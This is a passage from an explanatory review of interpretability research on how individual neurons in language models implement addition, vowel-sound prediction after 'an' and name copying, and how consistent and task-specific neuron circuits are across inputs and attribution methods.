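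To test whether the result is an ordinary sum, they copied it between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". In the second experiment, the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, appeared in over 60% of cases, and the copying never made a month more likely.

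This method can also show where an error occurs. The model often answers wrongly when asked, for example, which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of the tests on questions it had answered wrongly, copying the result into an addition prompt still produced the right sum. Here the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The model stores the sum as positions in several repeating cycles. For a cycle of length T, sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) give the position of a number n. If n is 14, its position in the cycle of length 2 shows that n is even, and its position in the cycle of length 5 shows that dividing n by 5 leaves a remainder of 4. Together, these two facts imply that the last digit is 4. Feucht and colleagues found cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. They found these cycles even when the model was answering questions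 about the 12 months or 7 weekdays.

They then identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block, whose output vectors write the sum. Each neuron's average activation, plotted against the sum, is a tuning curve that repeats with one of these periods. Its output vector points towards the directions that represent the same period. The neurons cluster by period, and the model uses them in all the tasks.

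Here the recordings agree with the weights, which is stronger evidence than either alone. The swapping tests acted on directions in the running vector, so they support the account of the sum more directly than the account of these 28 neurons. Changing the sum by adjusting its cycles required a signal ten times the normal strength. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these cycles alone may not fully override what the later layers compute.

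### Searching without a chosen task

In all these studies, researchers first chose a task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that recur across ordinary text, then investigated what each group does. Most of the team works at Goodfire, where Cammarata wrote his essay in defence of neurons.

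They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top answer with respect to that activation, and scored the neuron by the absolute value of the result.

They checked this score on the tasks that Feucht and colleagues had used. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons on plain addition and 14 of the 15 reference neurons for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from that layer would include fewer than one of the 28 on average.

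The researchers kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers and built a co-occurrence graph. Each neuron is a point, and two points are connected if both neurons appear among the top five of their layers on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. Two neurons that each appear on many prompts will often appear together by accident, so the researchers used a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of shared prompts exceeds its expected value.

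These are two invented pairs, with ten million prompts in total:

| | Rare pair | Common pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which each neuron appears | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected shared prompts | 10 | 100,000 |
| Actual shared prompts | 60 | 101,000 |
| z-score | About 16 | About 3.5 |

The common pair shares far more prompts, but only the rare pair would be connected, because a connection required a z-score of at least 8. A standard algorithm then divided the graph into densely connected groups, called communities. Shilov and colleagues ran it with six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 neurons that ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and called them "always on".

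### Three causal tests

Neurons that appear together may still do unrelated things, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. For each prompt and community, they chose some of the layers that contain the community's neurons. They then used zero ablation at the last token to measure three KL divergences from the intact model's prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL needed to pass |
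|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model is certain of the next token, a KL of 0.7 corresponds to lowering that token's probability to about 50%, and a KL of 0.2 to about 82%. The layer test is needed because a community can pass the sufficiency test without contributing to the prediction. If a prediction hardly depends on the chosen layers, removing almost all of their neurons will barely change it, whichever few remain.

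### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then looked at six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14.

A community that passes only on "an" prompts might still fail on many of them. To check, the researchers drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99. In one example, it changed the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

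The six MLP blocks contain 86,016 neurons. Removing all of them except the six neurons and the four always-on ones gave a median KL of only 0.053. Removing the six as well gave 3.15. Removing only the six gave a higher KL, 4.99, which suggests that the other neurons in these layers can push the prediction in the wrong direction when the six are absent.

On some prompts, removing the six did little. In "to give you an", for instance, the phrase itself is enough to suggest "example".

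To see how the six work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community passed the tests and removed the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the always-on ones. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six. These are some of the results:

| Neurons kept from the community | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
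| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All but layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Someone who removed the six neurons one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting". The neurons do not contribute equally, but several combinations are enough.

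Other communities are much less redundant. One group of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model predicts "Delta", but without the group it predicts "location". Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. The group may work with induction heads, which also copy earlier text, but the study did not test this.

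### How much of the text the communities cover

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. For a random baseline, the researchers did a smaller run in which they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities the same size. In that run, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.91%.

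Random groups pass surprisingly often because there are thousands of communities, and the search tries many combinations of layers for each. A community may also pass if it contains just one important neuron. The difference between 9.94% and 2.91% is therefore a better estimate of what the search adds than the coverage figure alone.

The smaller run also compared ways of choosing the neurons in the first place:

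| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation only, three versions | 2.53–2.74% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Choosing the most active neurons worked no better than shuffling. This direct comparison of recording with attribution on ordinary text shows that a strong activation is a poor indicator of whether a neuron affects the next word.

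The communities that passed explain only part of each prediction. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a community must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least 12. Most communities do simple things. Of the 5,281 that a language model classified, 42.3% completed common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% suppressed particular words. Only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation, such as an eight-neuron group for addition. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate.

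The search could have missed small groups of neurons in the remaining 90% of prompts, so those prompts don't show that most computation is spread over many neurons. The data may have had too few relevant prompts, or the algorithm may have split a group. The search also examined neurons only at the last token, so it would miss contributions from earlier positions. *ADAG* reports that in the first layer, the neuron that contributes most to the correct next token is at an earlier position more than half of the time.

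Coverage might be higher in a network designed to use few neurons at a time. *Sparse Transformer* built such a network and found a circuit of 11 neurons that reproduced a prediction of the word "eat" with a faithfulness of 0.95 when every other neuron was set to zero. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same faithfulness. Each circuit explains one prompt, so these results don't show whether the same neurons recur across prompts.

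### Consistency across inputs

A circuit for a task is more informative if the model uses the same units on different examples of that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this reuse in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the missing-name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions.

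For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers took the top 10% of units by attribution score. They counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then calculated reuse, the average share of an example's top units that belonged to the task's circuit.

Median reuse was 78% using RelP and 89% using EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients, when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. It fell to about 4% using either method when the units were individual neurons. Most of the neurons that scored highly on one addition problem did not score highly on most of the others.

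Reuse this low could still be compatible with a stable circuit of 200 neurons. The models had between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so 10% of them is at least 22,900. A reuse of 4% would leave more than 900 neurons in common, and many of the rest may have had very small effects. But neurons with small effects can't fully explain the low reuse, because neurons had much lower reuse than larger components at every circuit size tested, including the top 1%.

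Autoencoder features did not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits, but removing them did similar damage. The neuron circuits were bound to start out larger, because the 10% was a share of all neurons but only of the features that differed between two inputs. The size difference therefore need not contradict the finding that neurons and features give equally small circuits.

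### Specificity to a task

A consistent circuit may still not be specific to one task, since a model could use the same components for every task. To test this, the researchers removed each task's circuit in turn and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other five is removed. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing any one of the other circuits lowers it by 20, the gap is 40 points.

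They also measured necessity, which is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the set than from removing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. The table compares their results under zero and mean ablation.

| Units and attribution method | Necessity: zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points: zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
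| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Whether removed components were set to zero or to their mean, removing heads and blocks damaged other tasks nearly as much as the intended one, while removing neurons damaged the intended task much more than the others. The circuits of heads and blocks for different tasks consisted mostly of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for the six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks can rely on different neurons in the same block.

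The missing-name task is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A test with autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Removing the features shared by most examples did no harm, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A unit's recurrence across examples therefore does not show that it helps select the answer.

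This finding is a reason for some caution about the 200 agreement neurons, because the researchers selected them by average score over sentences with a fixed template, a method that favours units that recur. But the neurons also passed a sufficiency test, which units that represented only the template would fail. For the Dallas question, the only evidence that the steps recur comes from a single neuron tested on 50 questions.

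The communities avoid part of the problem because Shilov and colleagues did not assume that all the prompts in a human category use the same neurons. A set of science questions may require many different computations, and a faithful circuit might not reveal this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on datasets that mixed two tasks in equal parts. A circuit found on a mixture of arithmetic and missing-name prompts had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on names, while the circuit found on arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of only 0.04 on names. The mixed circuit evidently contained parts for both tasks, but this could not be seen from its high scores alone.

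Circuits also depend on the attribution method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG and RelP produced neuron circuits for the same task that shared on average only 16% of their combined neurons. For circuits of heads and blocks, the share was 23%, less than the 56% shared by EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. At least some of this disagreement could arise without either method being wrong. In the "an" community, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 could nearly reproduce the prediction, and so could those in layers 5 and 12. If one method found the first pair and another found the second, both circuits would be largely sufficient but share only one neuron. A set of neurons that passes a sufficiency test may therefore not be the only set that would pass.
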